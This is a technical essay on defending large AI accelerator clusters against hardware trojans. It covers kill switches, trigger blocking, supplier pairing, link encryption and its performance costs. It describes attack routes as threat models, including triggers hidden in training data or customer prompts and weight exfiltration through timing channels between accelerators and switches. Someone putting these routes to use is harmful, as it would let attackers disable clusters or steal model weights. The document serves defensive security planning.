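Two later papers extended scrambling to a dishonest manufacturer. Dziembowski, Faust and Standaert (2016), in *Private Circuits III*, divided each computation among several chips, and the version that others went on to build uses groups of three. Each chip receives only a random-looking share of the input, so a cheat code never arrives intact and a test looks the same as normal use. The buyer tests the chips a random number of times, up to *t*, and then uses them *n* times. An attacker who sets a counter to fire after testing has to guess when testing will end, and succeeds with a probability of at most *n*/*t*. Several groups do the same work, and a small trusted circuit takes a majority vote. With λ groups, the chance of a wrong output is at most:

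(4*n*/*t*)^⌈λ/2⌉

The brackets around λ/2 mean that it is rounded up.

In *Implementing Trojan-Resilient Hardware from (Mostly) Untrusted Components Designed by Colluding Manufacturers*, Bronchain, Dassy and colleagues (2018) built one group from programmable chips, using $120 of components. It encrypted 2.3 megabits per second, and they projected that faster connections would increase this 20-fold. They calculated that a system with 13 groups and seven days of testing could encrypt one gigabit with at most a 2⁻⁸⁹ chance of a wrong output. All the untrusted chips could come from one manufacturer, and the trusted circuit needed only a few hundred gates.

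But one gigabit takes about 22 seconds at the projected speed, so a week of testing allows only 22 seconds of use. That might be enough for a device that handles a cluster's encryption keys, but it would not be enough for an accelerator that has to run for years. The guarantee also does not cover trojans that communicate through physical side channels.

### Power cycling and hidden dates

A cluster's builder can apply cruder versions of these measures from outside the chip, where the foundry that made the accelerators can't remove them.

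A rack can't be reset every hundredth of a second, but a longer validation period would let the builder reset it much less often. Finished chips run at full speed, so the builder could test every accelerator under full load for two weeks and then cut the power to each rack once a week. The test must last longer than the time between power cuts and, because of triggers like the one in *FINN-Tro*, must also include more inferences than a chip will perform in that time. The test works only if someone would notice the payload while it runs, which is less likely if a chip quietly copies data than if it stops working.

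If a restart takes 30 minutes, restarting weekly takes up 0.3% of the cluster's time. Staggering the restarts keeps most of the cluster available, and in principle one spare rack could replace each of 336 others in turn. Ordinary bugs in uptime counters have shut down real equipment. If a malicious timer did get through testing and do the same, the racks would fail over several days instead of all at once, because staggered restarts leave their timers at different counts.

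Operators have to cut power at the rack's power supply, because a server's management controller normally stays on when the server is off. Many server boards also have a small battery that keeps the clock running. Network switches need their power cut the same way, although restarting one disconnects everything attached to it.

Power cycling doesn't help if the chip can get the date from somewhere else. The builder can remove timestamps from the messages that reach accelerators and block their access to network time services. Hiding the date completely is harder, because training data is full of dates and chatbot operators often put the current date in the prompt. The builder can also set the clocks on a few test servers years ahead, as companies did before the year 2000, and see whether anything breaks.

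### Why an air gap is not enough

An air-gapped cluster has no network connection to the outside world. An attacker can't send a command to a trojan if no message from outside reaches the chip. The air gap also limits what can leave the cluster, but only incoming messages matter for triggers.

Trippel and colleagues go further, arguing that data-based trojans cannot target air-gapped machines because the attacker has to interact with the chip after it enters service. This is reasonable for a machine that processes only its owner's data, but it fails for a cluster that trains on text from the public internet. An attacker can publish the trigger code on a web page, and the operator will carry it across the air gap with the training data. If the cluster answers prompts from customers, the attacker can also become a customer and send the code in a prompt.

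Research on AI hardware supports this. *HAMLOCK* (2025) describes a trojan that needs very little circuitry and responds when a chosen input drives particular neurons to unusually high values. *Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) covers chips that compute with pulses, as nerve cells do. A 15-millisecond input permanently jammed one neuron and caused later misclassifications, though the jammed neuron was easy to see in a plot of the network's activity.

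An air gap doesn't stop physical signals either. In *Remote Activation of Hardware Trojans via a Covert Temperature Channel*, Dash, Perkins and Gerdes proposed activating trojans through temperature changes. The trojans in *SenTrojan* (2026) sit in analog sensors and respond to specially shaped physical signals, so an attacker needs no software or digital access. Data centres contain many sensors, but reaching enough of them to affect a whole cluster would probably be difficult.

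### Masking the matrices

Since the cluster has to read outside data, the remaining option is to change the form in which the data reaches the chips. Most of an accelerator's work consists of multiplying a matrix of inputs, *X*, by a matrix of weights, *W*. A trusted processor could choose random invertible matrices *A*, *B* and *C* and have the accelerator compute

(*BXA*)(*A*⁻¹*WC*) = *B*(*XW*)*C*

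The trusted processor then removes *B* and *C* to recover *XW*. The accelerator has done the multiplication without receiving the original inputs or weights.

With fully random masks, preparing the matrices takes as much work as multiplying them. Masks that only shuffle and rescale rows and columns take far less work. Multiplying two matrices of 8,192 rows and columns takes about 1.1 trillion operations, while rescaling one of them takes 67 million. The larger difficulty is that a neural network applies non-linear functions between multiplications, and most masks must be removed before those functions are applied. Sending the data to a trusted processor and back for this at every layer would waste much of the accelerator's speed.

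Shuffling is an exception in the feed-forward parts of a model, where the non-linear function *f* treats each neuron separately. If *P* is a matrix that shuffles the neurons and *P*ᵀ reverses it, then

*f*(*XW*₁*P*)*P*ᵀ*W*₂ = *f*(*XW*₁)*W*₂

A trusted machine can shuffle the neurons each time it loads the model, which adds no work while the model runs. It can also renumber the tokens in the model's vocabulary. These steps interfere with triggers that depend on exact neuron positions or token numbers. On general-purpose accelerators, for example, HAMLOCK works only if the marked neurons run on the altered circuits, so shuffling should disrupt it unless the attacker also controls which circuits get the work. But a trojan that responds to an extreme value in any position would still fire, as would one that responds to a pattern of repeated tokens, because renumbering preserves that pattern.

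Clusters can also reorder their work. If a service sends each prompt to one of 100 copies of a model at random, the chance that ten given prompts all reach the same copy is 1 in 10¹⁸. However, the words within a prompt must stay in order, so a trigger code that fits in one prompt still arrives intact.

### What trigger blocking does for each payload

Trigger blocking is most useful against a kill switch. An attacker who wants thousands of chips to stop together needs a signal that reaches them all, and the easiest one without outside contact is time. Cutting power to the chips at staggered times and hiding the date from them keeps a timer from providing that signal if it loses its count when the power goes off. These measures don't stop timers that store their count, trojans that make chips wear out early, or trigger codes in the data, though a code has to reach many chips to stop a fleet.

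Blocking triggers protects against result corruption only in some cases. A trojan that always gave wrong answers would probably fail testing, so the attacker needs a trigger. But someone who wants to corrupt the answers to particular inputs can use those inputs as the trigger. Masking and shuffling make it harder to deliver a trigger that is an exact code, but they have no effect on trojans triggered by random timers.

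Blocking triggers does less to stop exfiltration than to stop kill switches or result corruption, and a builder should not rely on it to protect the weights. A trojan can copy the weights without changing any result, so it can run from the first day without a trigger and still pass the tests. If outsiders can use the model, their prompts can also carry commands to the trojan.

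## Defenses against a fleet-wide kill switch

Blocking triggers cannot stop every kill switch, so a builder also has to plan for one that fires. The damage then depends on how much computing power is left and how long it takes to restore the rest.

A kill switch can halt a chip until someone resets it or rewrites its firmware, or it can destroy the chip, which must then be replaced. If 60,000 accelerators halt and a reset restores them in an hour, the builder loses 60,000 accelerator-hours. If they are destroyed and replacements take six months, the builder loses about 264 million accelerator-hours.

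Some trojans fall between a temporary halt and immediate permanent damage. One that stores its count could halt a chip again soon after every reset, and one that wears out transistors would remove chips over months. The operator may not know at first whether a chip is halted or burned out, since either way it stops responding.

### Off-switches built on purpose

A manufacturer could also build a remote off-switch openly, for example to let a government disable smuggled chips. Unlike with a covert trojan, a cluster's builder can read the switch's specification and bargain over who holds the keys. The switch could still stop every chip at once, so it belongs in the same plan as trojans.

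Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes scattering thousands of small "security blocks" across an accelerator, each controlling a simple but essential operation, such as routing data left or right. Each block has a usage allowance, which is zero when the chip powers on. Licences add to the allowance, every operation reduces it, and the block stops working when none is left. To get a licence, the block sends out a random number, and whoever authorises the chip signs that number with a secret key and returns it. Petrie chose this dead man's switch because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded and offline. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100.

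Someone who wants to unlock a stolen chip has to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the logic around them, but a fault in just a few blocks may be enough to spoil the results of a legitimate owner's chip. Legitimate owners also depend on a steady supply of licences. Petrie notes that destroying all the licence keys would disable the chips permanently, and that cutting the network would stop them once their licences ran out. The proposed remedies are to keep backup copies of the keys in several places and to issue licences that last for days.

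Those long licences work badly with the weekly power cuts that protect against timers. A chip loses its whole allowance when the power goes off, so a rack that restarts while the licence service is unreachable stays down, even if its old licence had days to run. The operator would have to suspend the power cuts during any outage of the licence service. The power cuts would cause a bigger problem for one variant of the block, which uses no cryptography. It relies on a stored secret, reveals part of it with each licence, and is designed for about 100 licences in five years. Weekly restarts alone would need 260, which would expose most of the secret.

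Petrie also suggests requiring several parties to cooperate to issue a licence, so that one stolen key is not enough. However, the more parties that must agree, the fewer have to refuse to shut down the cluster. If any three of five parties can issue a licence, three must refuse before the chips stop, but if all five must agree, any one of them can shut down the fleet.

An attacker at the foundry could also misuse these blocks, since the design would already contain circuits that halt the chip. Petrie lists this threat and proposes countering it with audits and by imaging a sample of finished chips. Imaging has the limits described earlier.

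### Nvidia's denial and its location checks

Nvidia rejects built-in kill switches. Its chief security officer, Reber, wrote in the August 2025 post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that the company's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". The post argues that a built-in kill switch is a single point of failure that hostile actors would exploit. Its main example is the Clipper chip, a 1993 American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws.

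This is a good argument against a design with a single controlling key. It is weaker against Petrie's design, which could divide control among several parties, although every chip would still depend on the licence service. Nvidia's denial is weak evidence about trojans. Nvidia can vouch for what its own engineers put into a design, but other companies manufacture the chips, and an attacker at a foundry could add a trojan without Nvidia's knowledge.

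On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out accelerators) based outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their GPUs for audits by the US export-control agency and already covers more than 100,000 GPUs.

Nvidia's publications about this requirement don't include a power to disable chips. In December 2025, Nvidia wrote that the software could not modify the GPUs' configuration or operation, and repeated that the GPUs have no kill switches. In its May 2026 launch post, Nvidia describes a read-only program on each server that sends measurements to a cloud service. The service checks whether a GPU's firmware is genuine and returns a pass or a fail. Nvidia has released the program's source code, so operators can check what it does.

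The requirement gives Nvidia commercial power instead. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) describes the software as a condition of purchase for these companies, and adds that Nvidia has not said when the rule starts or what happens to operators that decline. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes an executive at a reseller with a hub in Malaysia who would install the tool if it helped customers get approval to buy GPUs. Losing access to new chips would hurt a cloud company, but its existing chips would keep running.

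Operators could still turn the software into a kill switch by accident. If a scheduler refuses to run jobs on any GPU that fails the integrity check, a fault or break-in at the checking service could idle the whole fleet. A safer policy would isolate individual GPUs that fail, but treat a sudden mass failure as an alarm for a person to investigate.

A US bill, the Chip Security Act, could change this. It would require ways to verify that exported chips have not gone to forbidden places. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) reports that Congress was negotiating it in November 2026 as part of the annual defence bill, with a final text expected in December. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, describes it as explicitly forbidding kill switches, but the clause it quotes only bars reading the bill as requiring them.

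The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* adds that the bill would have the Commerce Department assess whether further mechanisms are needed, possibly including a kill switch. The two accounts may rest on different versions of the bill, but they are compatible, because a bill can order a study of a feature without requiring the feature now.

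The term "kill switch" has yet another meaning in the AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July 2026. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). This requirement concerns developers' control over their own systems and would not defend against a trojan.

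### Why a training job should not span suppliers

How much work survives a kill switch depends on how the builder assigns jobs to chips. In synchronous training, each accelerator processes its share of a batch of data and calculates how the weights should change. The accelerators then add up their results over the network, and none can begin the next step until the sum is complete. If one stops responding, the others wait until the software times out and ends the job. Large models are also spread over many chips, so the missing accelerator may hold part of the model that neighbouring chips lack.

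Ordinary breakdowns show how sensitive a large training job is to failures. Meta reported in 2024 that training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs was interrupted unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Software restarted the job almost every time, because most interruptions involved few machines and replacements were available. If a kill switch disabled a third of the chips, there would be no spares left to replace them.

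Splitting a job across two suppliers' chips makes it more vulnerable, because a kill switch in either brand can stop it. For example, a training run that uses 30,000 accelerators from one supplier and 20,000 from another stops if either group fails. If each brand runs its own jobs, a kill switch in one leaves the other's jobs running. The builder should also keep each brand in its own group of racks, with its own network cards and management controllers, so that a kill switch in a shared part can't stop both groups.

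Cluster builders already tend to keep chip brands apart, because different chips run at different speeds and need different software. Separation usually fails at the network and storage, because sharing them across all racks is convenient. Some training methods let groups of chips work alone for long periods and combine their results occasionally, so they could tolerate losing a whole group.

Running a finished model is much less fragile. Each copy needs relatively few accelerators, so if 40% of the copies stop, the other 60% can keep answering requests.

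### Splitting 100,000 accelerators

Suppose a cluster has 100,000 accelerators, 60,000 from supplier A and 40,000 from supplier B. If a kill switch stops one supplier's chips, at least 40,000 accelerators still work. But if all the network switches come from a single supplier, a kill switch in them would leave nothing usable for large jobs.

Suppose the builder adds a second switch supplier, with X's switches connecting 60,000 accelerators and Y's connecting 40,000. The builder can pair the brands, putting all of A's accelerators on X's switches and all of B's on Y's, or cross them, so that each switch brand serves the same 60/40 mix of A's and B's accelerators. Crossing produces four groups: 36,000 of A's accelerators on X's switches, 24,000 of A's on Y's, 24,000 of B's on X's and 16,000 of B's on Y's.

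| Suppliers whose parts stop | Left with one switch supplier | Left when paired | Left when crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (accelerators) | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| B (accelerators) | 60,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| X (switches) | 0 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Y (switches) | Not used | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| A and X | 0 | 40,000 | 16,000 |
| A and Y | Not used | 0 | 24,000 |
| B and X | 0 | 0 | 24,000 |
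| B and Y | Not used | 60,000 | 36,000 |

In the column for one switch supplier, X makes all the switches.

Pairing and crossing give identical results when only one supplier fails. When an accelerator supplier and a switch supplier fail together, pairing is better in two of the four cases and crossing is better in the other two. An average of 25,000 accelerators survive across the four cases under either arrangement. Rearranging the cables doesn't change this average, because each accelerator survives in exactly one case whichever switch it is connected to. For instance, one of A's chips on an X switch keeps working only if B and Y are the pair that fails.

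The choice should therefore depend on which suppliers are likely to fail together. If A and X use one foundry while B and Y use another, the builder should pair A with X and B with Y, so that a compromise at either foundry disables only one side. If nobody knows which suppliers are likely to fail together, the choice depends on the minimum capacity the builder needs. A builder who needs at least 20,000 accelerators for essential services has them in three of the four cases when the brands are crossed, and in two when they are paired. Pairing is better for a builder who needs 30,000, because that many remain available in two cases, compared with one when the brands are crossed.

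Crossing also reduces the maximum job size, even when there is no attack. If each job stays on one accelerator brand and one switch brand, the largest possible job uses 60,000 accelerators when the brands are paired and 36,000 when they are crossed. The builder could let a job use all of A's chips across both switch brands, but either switch supplier could then stop that job.

The disadvantage of crossing grows with each additional part. If the builder also splits the network cards 60/40 and crosses them with everything else, losing the larger suppliers of accelerators, switches and cards together leaves 6.4% of the fleet, compared with 40% under consistent pairing. Pairing is also simpler, and for some parts it is hard to avoid. The switches inside an Nvidia rack are Nvidia's own, so a builder can cross brands only in the network between racks.

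### Fleets that failed by accident

No kill switch is publicly known to have stopped a data centre, but ordinary bugs have stopped many machines at once, and several of those bugs worked like timers.

In November 2019, the server maker HPE warned customers that some of its solid-state drives would fail after exactly 32,768 hours of operation, or about three years and nine months. The number is 2¹⁵, the point at which a common type of counter overflows. Neither the drive nor its data could be recovered after the failure. HPE also warned that drives installed together would probably fail at almost the same time, which defeats the usual practice of keeping copies on several drives. In March 2020 it announced a similar fault at 40,000 hours in other models. In both cases, a firmware update prevented the failure if the customer installed it in time.

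The 40,000-hour fault may have caused an outage at the discussion site Hacker News in July 2022. Drives in its main and backup servers failed within hours of each other after about four and a half years of use, or roughly 40,000 hours. The site came back the same day on rented cloud servers.

Processors have had milder versions of a kill switch. AMD disclosed that a core in its EPYC 7002 server processors could hang about 1,044 days after the last reset if the core had entered a certain sleep state. AMD planned no fix, but operators can clear the fault with a restart or prevent it by turning off the sleep state.

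The closest parallel to a fleet-wide kill switch is a pair of firmware faults in Nvidia's B200 GPUs. According to Google Cloud's *Known issues*, they can interrupt work once a machine has been running for more than 65 days. Resetting the GPUs clears the problem, and Google advises doing so at least every 60 days. In a forum thread, *Nvidia-smi hangs indefinitely after ~66 days*, one commenter reported the fault on a cluster of 256 B200s. An anonymous comment is weak evidence of scale, but machines that all started on the same day would probably fail at about the same time.

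A faulty update, rather than running time, caused the largest case. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, and machines that were switched off during that time were not affected. Many of the crashed machines could no longer start normally, and technicians had to repair them one by one. About 99% of the company's Windows sensors were back online ten days later.

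These accidents show that a fault on a fixed schedule can pass factory testing and reach a whole fleet without anyone trying to hide it. A deliberate attack would probably do more damage. The manufacturers could find their own bugs and, for the drives, distribute a fix before most customers were affected. Nobody can patch a malicious circuit out of a finished chip, though firmware might sometimes avoid its trigger. An attacker could also cause permanent damage, strike during a crisis and hit several companies that would then compete for the same replacements. Operators can usually trust the machines that survive an accident once someone has found the bug, but after an attack they would have to question every chip from the same foundry.

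Firing a kill switch reveals it, which helps the defender because an attacker can expect to use it only once and so has a reason to save it.

### Getting capacity back

Checkpoints limit how much work a kill switch destroys. If a job on 60,000 accelerators saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes, a sudden stop loses 15 minutes of work on average, or 15,000 accelerator-hours. But checkpoints don't restore the computing power, and the builder loses another 264 million accelerator-hours while waiting six months for replacements.

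They are also useful only if something can load them. The HPE fault shows why the builder should store copies on more than one make of drive. The builder should also practise restarting A's jobs on B's accelerators before an emergency, because a job set up for 60,000 chips needs rearranging to run on 40,000 of another kind.

Staggered start dates help against trojans that count running hours, even those that keep their count when the power is off. If the builder brings 100,000 accelerators into service evenly over 25 weeks, such a trojan would stop 4,000 in the first week and leave the operator up to 24 weeks to respond. The operator could switch off some of the remaining chips to save their hours for essential work. A cheaper version is to start a few hundred accelerators two months early and work them harder than the rest, so that they reach any limit first. Neither version helps if the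 trigger is a calendar date or a code in the data, because those triggers don't depend on the chip's age.

Even spares from the same supplier help against some triggers. If the trojan counts operating hours, a new chip starts from zero and should last as long as the one it replaces. A spare also misses any trigger sent while it is off. But it would fail soon after installation if the trigger were a date that had already passed, or if the attacker sent the code again. Spares from another foundry avoid this problem, provided that the software, racks and cooling can accommodate them.

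The main objection to spares is their cost. At an assumed $40,000 each, a spare for each of A's 60,000 accelerators would cost $2.4 billion, and newer products would make the spares obsolete within a few years. It is better to use B's chips for work that can wait, then move urgent jobs onto them if A's chips fail. Retired accelerators could serve as a slower reserve if the site has the power to run them.

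Switches and management controllers are better parts to stock as spares. They cost much less than the accelerators that depend on them, and in the example a single switch supplier could idle all 100,000 accelerators. Enough spare switches from another supplier could cut the outage from many months to perhaps days or weeks, most of it spent on installation.

Individual companies have limited reason to pay for these defenses. Nevo observes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that backdoors planted by a foreign adversary for use in wartime don't hurt a company's profits in peacetime. Nevo proposes that the US government map the AI supply chain, including parts with only one source, and consider strategic reserves of critical AI components modelled on the country's petroleum reserve.

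A public reserve could help several companies after a simultaneous attack, when private stocks would be too small. But accelerators age quickly and fit only certain systems, unlike oil, which keeps for decades and can be used by any refinery. The proposal does not specify the reserve's size, contents or cost. A stockpile of the latest accelerators would be expensive, and it might be useless if they came from the same foundry as the chips that failed. It seems better to start with switches, network cards and power controllers from several foundries, using the proposed map of single-source parts to decide which ones to buy.

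### Why encryption does not keep chips running

Encryption gives limited protection against a kill switch, because a timer inside a network switch can cut off traffic that the switch can't read. A network switch carrying only encrypted data is unlikely to receive a trigger code hidden in the contents, although addresses, packet sizes and timing could still carry a signal. Data is readable inside an accelerator, so a trojan there can respond to the contents as well as to a timer.

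Encryption can make an outage worse. If the only key to a checkpoint is locked inside accelerators that no longer work, the checkpoint is lost too, so the builder needs a copy of the key that doesn't depend on those accelerators.

The encryption devices can also fail. Thiergart and colleagues place two encryptors in series on a link. If each has an independent 5% chance of containing a trojan, there is a 0.25% chance that both do, but a 9.75% chance that at least one does and could shut down the link. To keep the link running as well as secret, the builder needs a separate route with its own pair of encryptors, ideally from two more suppliers.

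## What link encryption protects

Link encryption protects data as it travels between chips or buildings. It can stop most of the network from reading the weights, but it cannot keep a chip running. How much it protects depends on which chip contains the trojan.

### The path of one block of weights

Suppose one accelerator stores a block of weights that a second accelerator needs for its next calculation. The first accelerator reads the block from its memory and sends it over a link to a switch. The switch forwards it to the second accelerator, which stores it in its own memory and uses it. A long cable may also contain small chips that boost the signal.

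Without encryption, each of these chips can read the block. With link encryption, a circuit at the edge of the first accelerator encrypts the block on its way out, and a matching circuit in the second decrypts it on arrival. The switch and the cable chips handle only encrypted data and the address they need to deliver it. The block is still readable inside both accelerators.

Published descriptions disagree about whether data is also encrypted in the accelerators' memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) says it is, but *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) says it stays unencrypted both in memory and in the cores that do the arithmetic. Nvidia's own account fits the second description better. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and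 Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the GPU moves incoming data into a secured area of memory, decrypts it and then processes it. The security comes from denying other chips access, which does not protect against a trojan in the memory itself.

The weights also have to reach the first accelerator, usually from storage through the host processor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes two ways to encrypt them on the way. In one, only the accelerator has the key, and the host passes along data it can't read. In the other, the host decrypts the weights and encrypts them again under a key it shares with the accelerator. Nvidia's GPUs work the second way, since the driver on the host and the firmware in the GPU set up a shared key at start-up. A trojan in the host processor could therefore read the weights as they load, even though the link between host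 and GPU is encrypted.

### A trojan in the network

Encryption alone hides data but does not stop anyone from changing it. AES-GCM, the method Nvidia uses, encrypts data by combining it with a stream of random-looking bits. Without any other check, if a trojan in a switch flips one bit of the encrypted data, the same bit flips after decryption. If that bit is the sign of a number, the trojan could turn 0.7 into −0.7 without knowing either value.

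AES-GCM prevents this with authentication. The sender uses a secret key to calculate a tag from the encrypted data, and the receiver repeats the calculation. If the tags differ, the receiver rejects the data and reports an error. Each end keeps its own count of messages and uses it in the encryption, so an old message resent by a switch also fails the check.

A trojan in a switch can then stop a training run but can no longer quietly corrupt it, because each altered message causes an error and enough errors stop the job. The operator loses computing time but knows something is wrong. Ordinary electrical noise also causes errors, but simpler checksums catch most of them. Data that passes its checksum but fails its authentication tag check is more suspicious, so operators should count the two kinds of error separately.

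Authentication doesn't stop a kill switch in a network chip. Nertney and Mandakolathur list denial of service as outside the scope of Nvidia's protections.

### A trojan in the accelerator

The accelerator at each end of the link has the keys and the unencrypted weights. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to keep their keys in a dedicated secure component that the host can't access. This protects the keys from a compromised host, but a trojan elsewhere in the accelerator may not need the keys, because it can read the weights before they are encrypted.

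Authentication doesn't detect wrong arithmetic either, because the tag only confirms that nobody changed the data in transit. If a trojan makes the accelerator multiply incorrectly, the accelerator encrypts and tags the wrong answer just as it would a correct one.

Encryption can make a compromised accelerator harder to detect. The operator's network monitors can't read encrypted traffic, so they would miss one accelerator sending weights to another that doesn't need them. Only a limit at the cluster's boundary would then stop the weights from leaving.

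Nvidia's confidential mode, the setting that turns on these protections, also disables the GPU's performance counters because they might reveal secrets. Asad and Grunseid found that the usual profiling tools stop tracing the GPU's work in this mode, and that one of its timers can return negative values. An operator might have used these tools to spot a chip doing unexplained work. Nvidia offers a development mode that keeps the encryption and restores the counters, so a builder could run a few machines that way and look for anything odd.

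### What timing and volume reveal

A chip that can't read a message can still measure its size and record when it passed. The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, classes this kind of traffic analysis as a passive threat to networks.

The traffic inside a cluster is very regular. When each layer of a model is split across several accelerators, the accelerators have to add up their partial results twice per layer. An attacker who used a switch to count 160 bursts for each token could infer that the model has 80 layers. Burst size also gives a clue to the model's width. With eight requests at a time, 8,192 numbers per request and two bytes per number, each accelerator has 131,072 bytes to add to the sum. Traffic would also show when a training step ends or a checkpoint begins. These examples are inferred from how models run, not measured, and none of them gives an attacker the weights.

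A trojan in an accelerator that can read the weights could signal them to a second trojan in a switch by varying the timing of the accelerator's messages. At one bit per exchange and 100,000 exchanges per second, one accelerator would need about two and a half years to signal a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter. A thousand accelerators together would need about a day. The switch would still have to get the weights out of the cluster. Sending fixed-size messages at a constant rate would remove most of these timing patterns, but would use bandwidth for dummy data.

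### What current accelerators encrypt

Control SC-8(1) in the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires accelerators that handle protected weights to encrypt everything they send over chip-to-chip links. The encryption must keep the data secret and make any changes detectable. The accelerator must also cut off the host's access to the relevant memory before decrypting incoming data, and finish encrypting outgoing data before restoring that access.

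Nvidia's last three generations of accelerators differ in how close they come:

- **Hopper** encrypts traffic between host and GPU. In its eight-GPU mode, it leaves NVLink, Nvidia's link between GPUs, unencrypted. Nvidia removed the encryption to improve performance and checks the configuration of the switches instead. A trojan in a switch's circuitry would probably pass that check and could read everything the GPUs exchange.
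- **Blackwell** also encrypts NVLink, for groups of up to eight GPUs. Its switches no longer need to be trusted with the data.
- **Rubin** extends this to a whole rack. According to VentureBeat, the Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and is the first rack-scale system to do so.

In a large cluster, the builder also has to encrypt the traffic between racks. *Scaling Distributed Machine Learning with In-Network Aggregation* (2019) notes that data centres generally encrypt traffic in the network card. This makes the data unreadable in switches and cables, but the card receives it unencrypted. Protecting the data from a trojan in the card requires encrypting it in the accelerator, or at least in the host.

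### What it costs

Two companies that sell confidential computing published measurements in 2026, and so did Nvidia in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. All three compared the same machines with confidential mode on and off, so the figures include the effects of more than link encryption.

| Measured by | Hardware | Work | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 4 B200s (Blackwell) | Running a 229-billion-parameter model | About 1.5% |
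| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s (Blackwell) | Running the same model | About 3% |
| Nvidia | B300s (Blackwell) | Running a 397-billion-parameter model | 1% to 7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s (Blackwell) | Training | 10% to 13% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300s (Blackwell) | Fine-tuning all weights of a 70-billion-parameter model | 21% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200s (Hopper) | Fine-tuning all weights of a 31-billion-parameter model | 18% |

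Encryption slows a model only slightly if the software is suited to it, but Asad and Grunseid measured performance losses of 30% to 40% with software that was not. The losses arise mainly because the host has to send each command to the GPU over an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds per command. In a test that imitated one step of text generation, sending 181 separate commands made the step take 2.41 times as long as without encryption. When the GPU recorded the commands once and replayed them as a group, the step took 1.04 times as long.

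It is less clear why training slows down more. Asad and Grunseid attribute all of the training slowdown to encrypted communication between GPUs, but Verma and Drean found a similar slowdown on Hopper, where that communication isn't encrypted. Large transfers between GPUs kept 94% of their normal speed on Hopper and 89% on Blackwell, and small exchanges took roughly 10 microseconds longer on both. Verma and Drean attribute most of the delay to bookkeeping in Nvidia's firmware. If they are right, encrypting the links slows training fairly little, and better firmware could reduce the rest of the slowdown. However, their training figures come from one run in each mode, with different models on the two GPU generations.

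If a loss of 10% to 13% held across a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, it would be equivalent to losing 10,000 to 13,000 of them. This is a rough guide at best, because the tests used eight GPUs in one server and didn't include encrypted traffic between servers.

### Switches that add up gradients

Accelerators can add up their gradients, the numbers that show how the weights should change, by passing partial sums among themselves. Some switches can also add the gradients in transit and send back the total, instead of only forwarding data.

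Using the switch saves a lot of traffic. If *N* accelerators each hold *S* bytes of gradients and pass sums around a ring, each must send

2*S*(*N* − 1)/*N*

bytes. With eight accelerators and 10 GB of gradients, that is 17.5 GB each. If the switch does the adding, each accelerator sends its 10 GB once. Chrapek, Khalilov and Hoefler (2023), in *HEAR*, cite earlier work in which summing in the network cut delays by a factor of 3 to 18 and made applications 1.5 to 5.5 times as fast.

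With ordinary encryption, a switch has to decrypt the numbers before it can add them, so it could read the gradients and change the total without the accelerators noticing. Blackwell avoids this in confidential mode by turning off summation in the switches and having the GPUs do the adding. The training slowdowns in the table include the effect of this change, but neither benchmark measures it separately. Verma and Drean expect the effect to be larger when accelerators split each layer between them than when each hosts different parts of the model (expert parallelism), because most of the traffic in expert parallelism doesn't consist of sums.

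*Scaling Distributed Machine Learning with In-Network Aggregation*, an early proposal for summing gradients in switches, suggested that users might leave training traffic unencrypted. This is a poor choice for anyone worried about stolen weights, because in fully sharded training the accelerators send one another weights as well as gradients, so a single compromised switch could collect a large part of the model.

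A switch can add encrypted numbers without decrypting them if the encryption allows it. In HEAR, a system built by Chrapek and colleagues, each machine adds a secret random number to its value before sending it. The switch sums the disguised values, and the receivers subtract the sum of the random numbers. Suppose all arithmetic wraps around at 100. One machine disguises 12 by adding 95, which gives 7, and another disguises 30 by adding 41, which gives 71. The switch adds 7 and 71 to get 78. The random numbers sum to 136, or 36 after wrapping, and 78 − 36 is 42, the correct total.

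HEAR reached about 80% of the network's normal throughput, but its main purpose is secrecy, and this kind of encryption doesn't by itself reveal tampering. If the switch added 5 to a total of 42, the receivers would get 47 and see no error. A builder who fears exfiltration more than result corruption could accept that risk, but one who fears both should probably give up summing in the switches. It is worth asking Nvidia whether Rubin's switches still add up gradients when the rack is encrypted. If they do, they must either be able to read the numbers or use a method like HEAR's.

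### Two encryptors in series

Traffic between buildings passes through cables that the builder may not control. SC-8(1) requires encryptors at each end that meet level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for encryption equipment. It also requires two encryptors in series, from different suppliers, following the NSA's "Rule of Two". NSA's *Capability Packages* describes a design for sending classified information over an untrusted network through two nested, independent encryption tunnels.

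The first encryptor receives readable data and encrypts it, and the second encrypts the result again before it leaves the building. If only the second has a trojan, it has nothing readable to leak. If only the first has one, the trojan can read the data, but the second encryptor encrypts anything it sends, so someone tapping the cable would get only encrypted data and whatever the first encryptor could signal through timing.

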